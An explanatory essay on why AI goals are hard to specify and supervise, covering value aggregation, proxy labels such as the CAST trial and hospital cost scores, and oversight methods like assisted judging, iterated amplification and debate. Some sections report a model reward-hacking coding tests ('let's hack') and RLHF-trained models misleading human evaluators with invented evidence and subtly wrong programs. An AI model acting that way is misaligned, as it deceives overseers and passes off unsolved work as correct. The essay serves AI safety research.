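The number of bits needed doubles when the number of objectives doubles, quadruples when the number of parties doubles, and triples when the tolerance tightens from 0.1 to 0.001. Unlimited computing power does not reduce it. The result gives only the rate of growth, not the constant factor. If that constant were 1, then 100 objectives, 10 parties and a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, which is modest. The number of bits becomes impractically large when there are astronomically many objectives, for example a separate one for every possible situation.

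Nayebi gives a stronger bound, in which the communication required is also multiplied by the number of possible states. It applies only to methods in which the parties first settle on common starting beliefs and each message then shifts beliefs by a limited amount. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should agree on a short list of values.

In this model, though, everyone uses the same scoring function for a given objective. The parties are like two managers who agree on what makes a recruit productive but disagree about whether one applicant will be. The model does not cover a case where one manager thinks the firm should favour local applicants and the other thinks this is unfair. Exchanging evidence about the applicants may never resolve that disagreement.

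The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls human disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues). It suggests finding procedures that people accept as legitimate for balancing views, as many institutions do with voting, and studying how specifications respect the law. It also warns against "pluralism washing", where technical work on balancing opinions distracts from deeper problems of bias and power.

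A group's majority preferences sometimes cannot be written as a reward function. Suppose three members of a hiring panel rank three policies, A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function gives each policy a number, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. No reward function can therefore reproduce the majority's preferences. Someone has to choose a rule for resolving the cycle, and the panel's votes do not determine which rule to use.

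Conflicts like this can also arise within one person. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common scale. If so, the exchange rate missing from the trade-off between privacy and accuracy may not exist. Developers can avoid committing to weights by keeping every option that no other option beats on all counts. But the system must eventually act on one of them, and Spizzirri argues that this choice brings the weights back, is arbitrary, or is left to a person each time. Philosophers still dispute Berlin's view. People make such choices every day, and can make them well without a formula to give a developer.

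### Would a plain-language description do?

Perhaps a goal does not need to be written as a formula. An engineer can write "keep the power on, and do not weaken any safety limit or test to do it", and a modern language model will understand the instruction. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that human values cannot be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years, and that language models are already good at moral judgement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the myth of a "dumb superintelligence", a machine clever enough to overpower people yet unable to work out what they meant. Marklund and colleagues cite both when they note that researchers disagree widely about the risk.

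This objection seriously weakens the arguments above. "Use a different product in each room" states in seven words a goal that no Markov reward can express in the robot's original setting. No one could finish a list of everything the word "discriminate" covers, but a model trained on millions of descriptions of discrimination can apply the word to cases the writer never considered.

Pre-training also reduces how much information the designer has to supply. Marklund and colleagues count any data that tells the agent about people's wishes as part of the message, including pre-training text. A trillion words carry at least something like a trillion bits. If only one bit in a hundred thousand concerned what people value, that would be 10 million bits, well above the 2.3 million in the worked case. Most of that text already exists because people wrote it for other reasons, so the designer need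 only add a short document that points to the relevant part. Bengio and colleagues describe published specifications and "constitutions", which set out in ordinary language how a model should behave, as an emerging best practice, and some developers also train models on them. Pérez-Acle says that his impossibility proofs do not make a short constitution useless.

Understanding a goal is different from being trained towards it. Even if a model can describe exactly what the engineer wants, training will still strengthen the behaviour that earns reward. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that found weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. Its words suggest that, unlike the bicycle that rode in circles, it could tell the intended solution from one that merely scored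 well, so explaining the task more clearly would probably not have helped much.

Defenders of plain language can reasonably reply that training can reward a model for following the document, because a language model can read the document and score each output against it. This score is a much better proxy than counting passed tests, but it still fails wherever the grading model misjudges an output. The hacking case shows that a model can understand a goal without pursuing it, but a plain-language document still seems to be usually better than a hand-written formula. Bengio and colleagues themselves report that research and incident analysis have improved how developers write specifications.

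A written goal cannot settle a question that its writers never decided, however well it is read. Spizzirri observes that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. When free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy clash, a system that moderates online posts must decide which comes first. Bengio and colleagues give the example of laboratory protocols in biology that serve both useful and dangerous experiments. Some harmful projects can also be split into steps that are each harmless, so a rule about single requests will miss them. A model that understands language well will fill these gaps with sensible guesses, but the writers might have decided differently.

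The wording of a goal can also stop matching what its writers meant. Spizzirri gives the example of a system trained to be transparent at a time when this meant giving clear explanations. Later, the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answer. Clear explanations used to be accurate ones too, so the document did not need to specify which of the two "transparent" meant.

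Spizzirri therefore blames the freezing of specifications, not specification itself. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring, but argues that more autonomous systems need specifications that people keep revising. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't estimate how often fixed specifications fail. But it fits with Marklund and colleagues' expectation that feedback during an agent's work would make the designer's job easier, and a document in ordinary language is at least easy to revise.

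An employer would convey far more to a language model by telling it to "treat applicants fairly" than by imposing any penalty for unequal selection rates. But to train the model on that instruction, the employer still needs someone or something to judge whether each of its decisions was fair.

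## When can a goal be stated but not labelled?

A developer can state a goal clearly and still lack the labels needed to train a model on it. "Will this borrower repay?" and "Will this patient live longer on this drug?" are clear questions, but training requires recorded answers for many individual cases. Leaving aside tasks that even an expert with plenty of time cannot judge, there are five common reasons why labels are missing. In each case, developers tend to use a stand-in label.

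| Why the label is missing | Case | Stand-in label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert time is costly | How good a chatbot's answer is | The preference of a less expert rater |
| The outcome arrives late | Whether a heart drug prevents deaths | Whether it suppresses irregular heartbeats |
| Nobody sees the road not taken | Whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court | What released defendants did |
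| Nobody can observe the quantity | How much care a patient needs | How much the patient's care costs |
| Judges disagree | Which of two pieces of work is better | The majority view |

### Expert time

The toy problems of Christiano and colleagues needed more than ten million examples. At $50 a label, even ten million would cost $500 million. Teaching a language model a new task usually takes far fewer labels, but each one can cost more. In GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work like those they produce in their jobs. Reviewing one piece took an expert nearly two hours on average, worth about $86 at typical wages. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the expense of human preferences as one reason developers train on proxies.

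The usual way to save money is to ask people who know less or who spend less time. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known result. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers even when these are less informative, and models fine-tuned on their ratings write longer and better-formatted answers. A later section covers the effects of training a reward model on these judgements.

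#### Rare failures

Testing needs labels too, and the bill grows as failures become rarer. Suppose a developer wants to show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a chatbot failing at exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

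0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Statisticians shorten this to the "rule of three", under which about 3/p cases are needed if none fail. At $50 a case, 30,000 cases cost $1.5 million.

That budget assumes the experts find no failures. If they find one, the developer needs about 47,400 cases to support the same claim. A chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

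The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones the chatbot will have in use, and that the experts notice every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many test conversations. A cheap automatic filter can pick out suspicious conversations for the experts to read, but measuring how many failures it misses means paying experts to read conversations it did not flag, where failures are even rarer.

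Collecting failures to train on is just as slow. If 1 case in 10,000 is a failure and each check costs $50, random checking costs an average of $500,000 per failure found.

### Outcomes that arrive late

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting that they would prevent deaths too. A heart recording can show within days whether a drug suppresses extra beats, but finding out whether it prevents deaths takes a large, long trial. Doctors were using the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

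The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the expectation that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths. It admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or take a placebo. In 1989 the investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In their final report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), after an average of ten months. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate.

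Extra heartbeats did predict death, but a measurement can predict an outcome even if some ways of changing the measurement don't change the outcome to match.

#### The surrogate index

Economists have the same difficulty with programmes whose effects take years to appear, such as job training or smaller school classes. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) work out when short-term measurements can replace the long-term outcome. Their method combines data from an experiment with an older dataset. The experimental data show who received the programme and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. The older dataset records short-term and long-term outcomes, but not who received any programme.

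From the older data, researchers estimate μ(s, x), the average long-term outcome of people with short-term results s and background characteristics x. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then compute it for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated effect is

average of μ(s, x) among those treated − average of μ(s, x) among those not treated

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5-point rise in the percentage of pupils who graduate, and each reading point with a 0.3-point rise. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. The weights come from the data, so nobody has to guess how much reading matters compared with maths.

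The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same background characteristics, receiving the treatment is as good as random. A randomised experiment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: once the short-term results and background are known, knowing who was treated reveals nothing more about the long-term outcome.
- *Comparability*: people with the same short-term results and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets.

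Surrogacy failed in CAST because the drugs affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture. Patients on the drugs had heart recordings similar to those of patients with naturally few extra beats, but the drugs' other effects were still present. Athey and colleagues show that when surrogacy or comparability fails, the method still measures the effect on the outcome as predicted from the surrogates. In CAST, that would have been the number of lives that reducing extra beats was predicted to save, without subtracting the deaths the drugs caused.

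Using several surrogates helps. A company that learns from informative advertisements that clicks correlate with purchases will overestimate sales if it then judges a clickbait advertisement by its clicks. Adding the time visitors spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people who fall for clickbait tend to leave quickly.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at the other three. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments gave estimates close to Riverside's true long-run effects. For average employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the estimate from waiting nine years. The index gives two people with identical early records the same prediction, so differences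 in their later lives add no noise.

Researchers cannot check the assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in past studies. The Riverside test would be one entry, and it is much stronger evidence for using the same six quarters with similar training programmes than for using them elsewhere.

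Hidden causes can make the index misleading even if the treatment works entirely through the short-term results. People with a lot of free time use an app more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. A redesign that gets more clicks does not give anyone more free time, so an index learned from past users overestimates its long-term effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can cause a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement goes up while long-term retention goes down. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both develop corrections. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) reports a clear violation of surrogacy in empirical data.

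#### How often do early results mislead?

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem. They run thousands of experiments a year, most far shorter than the periods they care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The simplest surrogate, the short-run value of what the company wants in the long run, was often hard to improve on.

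Most of the exceptions concern content quality. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

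Two months is not very long, and the participants thought that systematic public evidence was scarce. Companies also tend to stop experiments that go badly, so the long ones are biased towards good results. The narrow error margins of a surrogate index can mislead because they leave out the risk that its assumptions are false. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, though even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works.

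Machine learning calls for further caution because most of this evidence concerns changes that people designed to improve a product, whereas training searches for whatever raises the score. In one participant's example, people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so a team sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

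### The road not taken

A judge in a bail hearing decides whether a defendant can wait for trial at home. The court later learns whether released defendants came back, but nobody learns whether detained defendants would have. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a label.

Banks have the same gap in their records, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have defaulted. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications, lends to 600 people, and 30 of them default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%. In place of the missing outcomes, the bank assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like borrowers with similar records. But the loan records are consistent with any default rate for all applicants from 3%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would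 have. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

The assumption that rejected applicants would have turned out like accepted ones with the same records is doubtful, because the people who made the decisions often knew things that the records leave out. A loan officer may have refused someone after a worrying conversation, so that person is probably a worse risk than a borrower with identical paperwork. An employer that trains a model on past recruits' performance has the same problem, because it has no performance records for the people it turned away.

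Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way round this for bail in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail, until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm left free had a real label, so the researchers could compare its choices with the stricter judge's without guessing. The method can only test a rule that jails more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of replacing the judges entirely, the researchers had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants from similar released ones. This simulation suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime, defined to include missed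 court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

A lender can also get the missing labels by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but a court can hardly release defendants at random to collect data.

### Quantities nobody can observe

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to score patients. The industry estimates that such software covers about 200 million people a year.

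The goal is to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, and only one of these happens. Developers therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need benefit most. Need has no agreed measure, but insurance claims record costs for everyone, so developers train the software to predict how much each patient's care will cost next year.

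In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used software product, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The software did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and other patients above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

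At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fair cut-off by replacing the healthiest White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

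The software predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the difference in cost comes from barriers such as transport and time off work, as well as discrimination and lower trust in doctors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check of its validity as a measure, because it is reliable, well measured and a good predictor of how much care people use.

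To see how much depended on the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. They then looked at the 3% or so of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
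| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but none was far behind on the other measures. A developer comparing them on accuracy alone could have chosen any of the three, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

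Doctors' review of the scores did little to correct the under-representation of Black patients. They made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

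The count of illnesses is also a stand-in, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the study measured. The researchers list similar substitutions in other fields: police software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects where officers look, and hiring software predicts supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' biases. The employer's good productivity records may therefore be biased too.

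### Judges who disagree

Even willing, well-paid experts disagree. In GDPval, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. The software maintainers in METR's study often disagreed with their projects' past decisions.

How much disagreement between experts matters depends on why they disagree. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and two equally accurate experts make mistakes independently and agree 70% of the time. If each is right with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7, which gives q ≈ 0.82. A majority vote of three such experts is right about 91% of the time. More labels therefore reduce the errors behind this kind of disagreement, but three labels per comparison cost three times as much as one.

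Voting does not help if the experts want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. Perhaps all of them find the choice close and would answer differently tomorrow, or perhaps two groups hold firm and opposite views. A single label of "blunt" or a score of 0.6 would be the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues describe this merging of varied, context-dependent values into one number as a source of the gap between the proxy and the real goal in training on human feedback. Developers can at least preserve the evidence of a split by keeping each rater's answers separate.

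### Combining cheap labels with a few expert ones

Developers often have many cheap labels and a few good ones. Pooling them works badly. If a model is trained on 100,000 judgements from medical students and 1,000 from experienced doctors, it learns to answer like a student, and collecting more student judgements makes it imitate students more closely.

Zhu and colleagues ask when cheap labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed. In their example, two patients in their twenties complain of morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache on waking can be a sign of something serious and orders a blood test. The student is wrong about both patients but right to give them the same diagnosis, so one correction from the experienced doctor fixes both.

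In their method, a model first learns from the cheap labels how to sort questions and phrase answers. The developer then freezes those parts and uses the expert labels to train only a small "adapter", which changes the answer to each type of question. If 10,000 different questions fall into 50 types, the experts need to correct 50 answers instead of 10,000.

The proof requires four conditions:

- The cheap and expert judges treat the same questions as alike. If two questions get the same answers from one, they get the same answers from the other.
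- Every answer the expert would give to some question is one that the cheap judge gives to some question, even if to the wrong one.
- The answers vary in only a limited number of ways, which Zhu and colleagues call D dimensions.
- Questions that get nearly the same answer from the cheap judge do not get wildly different answers from the expert.

A medical student might meet these conditions. Zhu and colleagues would not expect anonymous crowd workers to meet them, because people without medical training may not notice which details of a complaint matter.

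Under these conditions, the number of expert labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly exponentially with D. Without the cheap labels, it grows the same way with D′, the much larger number of dimensions needed to describe the questions themselves. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a factor of 10³ when D = 3 and 10¹⁰ when D′ = 10. The theorems show that these numbers of labels would be enough, but they do not prove that a developer without cheap labels would need that many, so practical savings could be much smaller.

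Developers can also use expert judgements to repair an easily computed scoring rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use people's preferences between pairs of attempts to learn a correction, which they add to a hand-written reward. This is meant to require fewer preferences than learning a whole reward from scratch.

The hospital software shows why the condition about treating the same cases as alike matters. A Black patient with five chronic illnesses and a White patient with four could get the same cost score. An adapter that uses only the score must give both patients the same output, however many expert labels the hospital buys. The manufacturer's repair worked because it returned to the claims data, which still contained the difference, and trained on a better label.

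## What if nobody can judge the answer?

A wrong label is harder to notice than a missing one, such as the label a bank knows it lacks for an applicant it refused. Almost anyone can say whether a long report seems sound or a program looks correct, so these labels are easy to collect. But if the work is too long to read, too technical to follow or too persuasive to doubt, the label reflects only how good the work looked.

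### How judges go wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens to human judges when a model trains on their approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They chose two tasks with known answers so they could mark the judges as well as the model. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

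Asking people to judge every attempt during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic stand-ins. For the reading questions, they trained two reward models to predict people's judgements. They trained one on careful judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

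Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the model was right. The evaluators became worse judges:

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
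| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on each verdict after the model's training (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actually being correct, it got better at the task and misled people far less often, so the problem was the original reward.

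The time limits account for some of this. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three minutes. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it. The models were also small, with 7 billion weights each.

People still miss errors in the work of newer systems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself. Some of its work contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants missed these defects because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault, yet they were often highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with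 large effects.

Training a system on systematically mistaken judgements can make the errors harder to find later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do research. The system will repeat the mistakes, and later reviewers are unlikely to catch them because they tend to share the blind spots of the people who supplied the judgements.

### Giving the judge an assistant

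One remedy is to let an AI system help the judge. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the sort that come up in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They selected for questions that AI models often get wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. The most common answer among three people working without help was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

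The people and Sonnet made different mistakes. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so anyone who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues then showed raters up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers, in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. Raters improved by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. Because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, the improvement added 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the decline removed 5.6. The decline matters more for supervision, because a judge who is right only when the model is right cannot correct the model's mistakes. In one set of questions about whether models were lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong, raters who chose a listed answer picked the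 correct one only 11% of the time.

In a second method, Google's Gemini model divided each task into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Accuracy rose to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. On one dataset Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 set-ups for choosing automatically between the human answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the human answers or only the model's, whichever were better overall.

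These comparisons were not a randomised experiment, and on two of the datasets the models being judged could search the web but the assistants helping people judge them could not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

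Experts checking an AI judge have a similar problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If one rating in ten were wrong, they would object to about 4 wrong ratings and 9 correct ones in every 100, so about two out of three objections would be false alarms.

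An assistant can also criticise an answer instead of suggesting one, which gives the judge reasons to disagree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented flaws. One of those studies found that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so having better critics does not necessarily make judging easier.

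### Splitting the task: iterated amplification

Nobody can tell at a glance which of two transit systems is better, which is why Christiano and colleagues placed that task beyond human judgement. But a person could compare the designs with good answers to smaller questions, such as what each would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. Those questions split further, until the pieces are small enough for one person to answer. Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training method called iterated amplification, in which four processes run at the same time:

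1. A person receives a question and asks smaller questions that would help to answer it. The current model answers these, the person combines the answers, and the system records every decision the person made.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in asking the smaller questions and in combining the answers.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and works through many more questions, with the current model again answering the smaller ones.
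4. The current model trains on the results, and so learns to give in one step an answer that previously took a team.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it knows those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. No external score defines a good answer. The model learns that from how the person combines the easier answers, including any value judgements, such as how much disruption a cheaper railway is worth.

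In one of the five test tasks, a fixed rule repeatedly rearranges 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up, such as item 5 after 20 rearrangements. The questioner can look up the effect of only one rearrangement, so it asks the model where item 5 will be after 10, and then where an item starting from that position will be after 10 more. Once the model can handle 2 or 3 rearrangements, the questioner and model together can handle 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

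In all five tasks a hand-written program took the person's place:

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated rearrangement | Where is an item after k rearrangements? | Ask about half of them, twice | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of a variable? | Ask for the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Labelled groups | What is the label of the group containing a point? | Ask for a point nearer to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
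| Shortest path | How far is one point from another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Pattern search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Fix one open place as 0, then as 1, and add | 10,000 |

At $50 each, the 24,000 decisions amplification needed would cost $1.2 million, while the tens of millions of labels supervised learning needed would cost at least $500 million. But amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computing per question.

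The method relies on people being able to split a task so that several copies of the model, working together, do better than one copy alone. The split need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a 10% improvement would be enough to learn from, and they point out that human organisations often outperform individuals. But the tasks in their experiments all had exact, known ways to split them, so the experiments could not show whether people can split real tasks, as they acknowledge.

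Some tasks look hard to split into parts. A computer network may be insecure because of two settings that are each harmless on their own, and a team that checks every setting separately will miss the flaw. Errors can also accumulate. Suppose the model gets 99% of the simplest questions right, and each harder level needs two correct answers from the level below. If mistakes are independent and none are corrected, accuracy four levels up is 0.99^16, or about 85%.

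The limited evidence about people who work on pieces of a task is discouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who worked through subtasks scored 25.1 points lower on questions the AI got right than people who just saw the AI's top two answers. But the AI chose the subtasks in both that study and Shi and colleagues' work, whereas in amplification the person chooses them.

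### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two copies of a model. Both see a question, each gives its own answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy made the most useful true statements. One copy's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, advising a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge never needs a list of everything relevant to holidays, because each side raises its strongest objection to the other's suggestion.

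#### The argument from complexity theory

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge cannot count the primes. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether Alice's figures add up in each round. If Alice tells the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

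In complexity theory, a judge who can run only fast checks on a finished answer can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

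*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

The debaters may have to do far more work than the judge, since Alice needs to know how many primes there are. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games that favour the side with the correct answer even if that side can do only a limited amount of computing. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that this restriction excludes answers whose computation cannot be written out briefly enough for a person to check. He adds that the proofs cover only mathematically precise questions and that debate needs a judge who is correct and unbiased.

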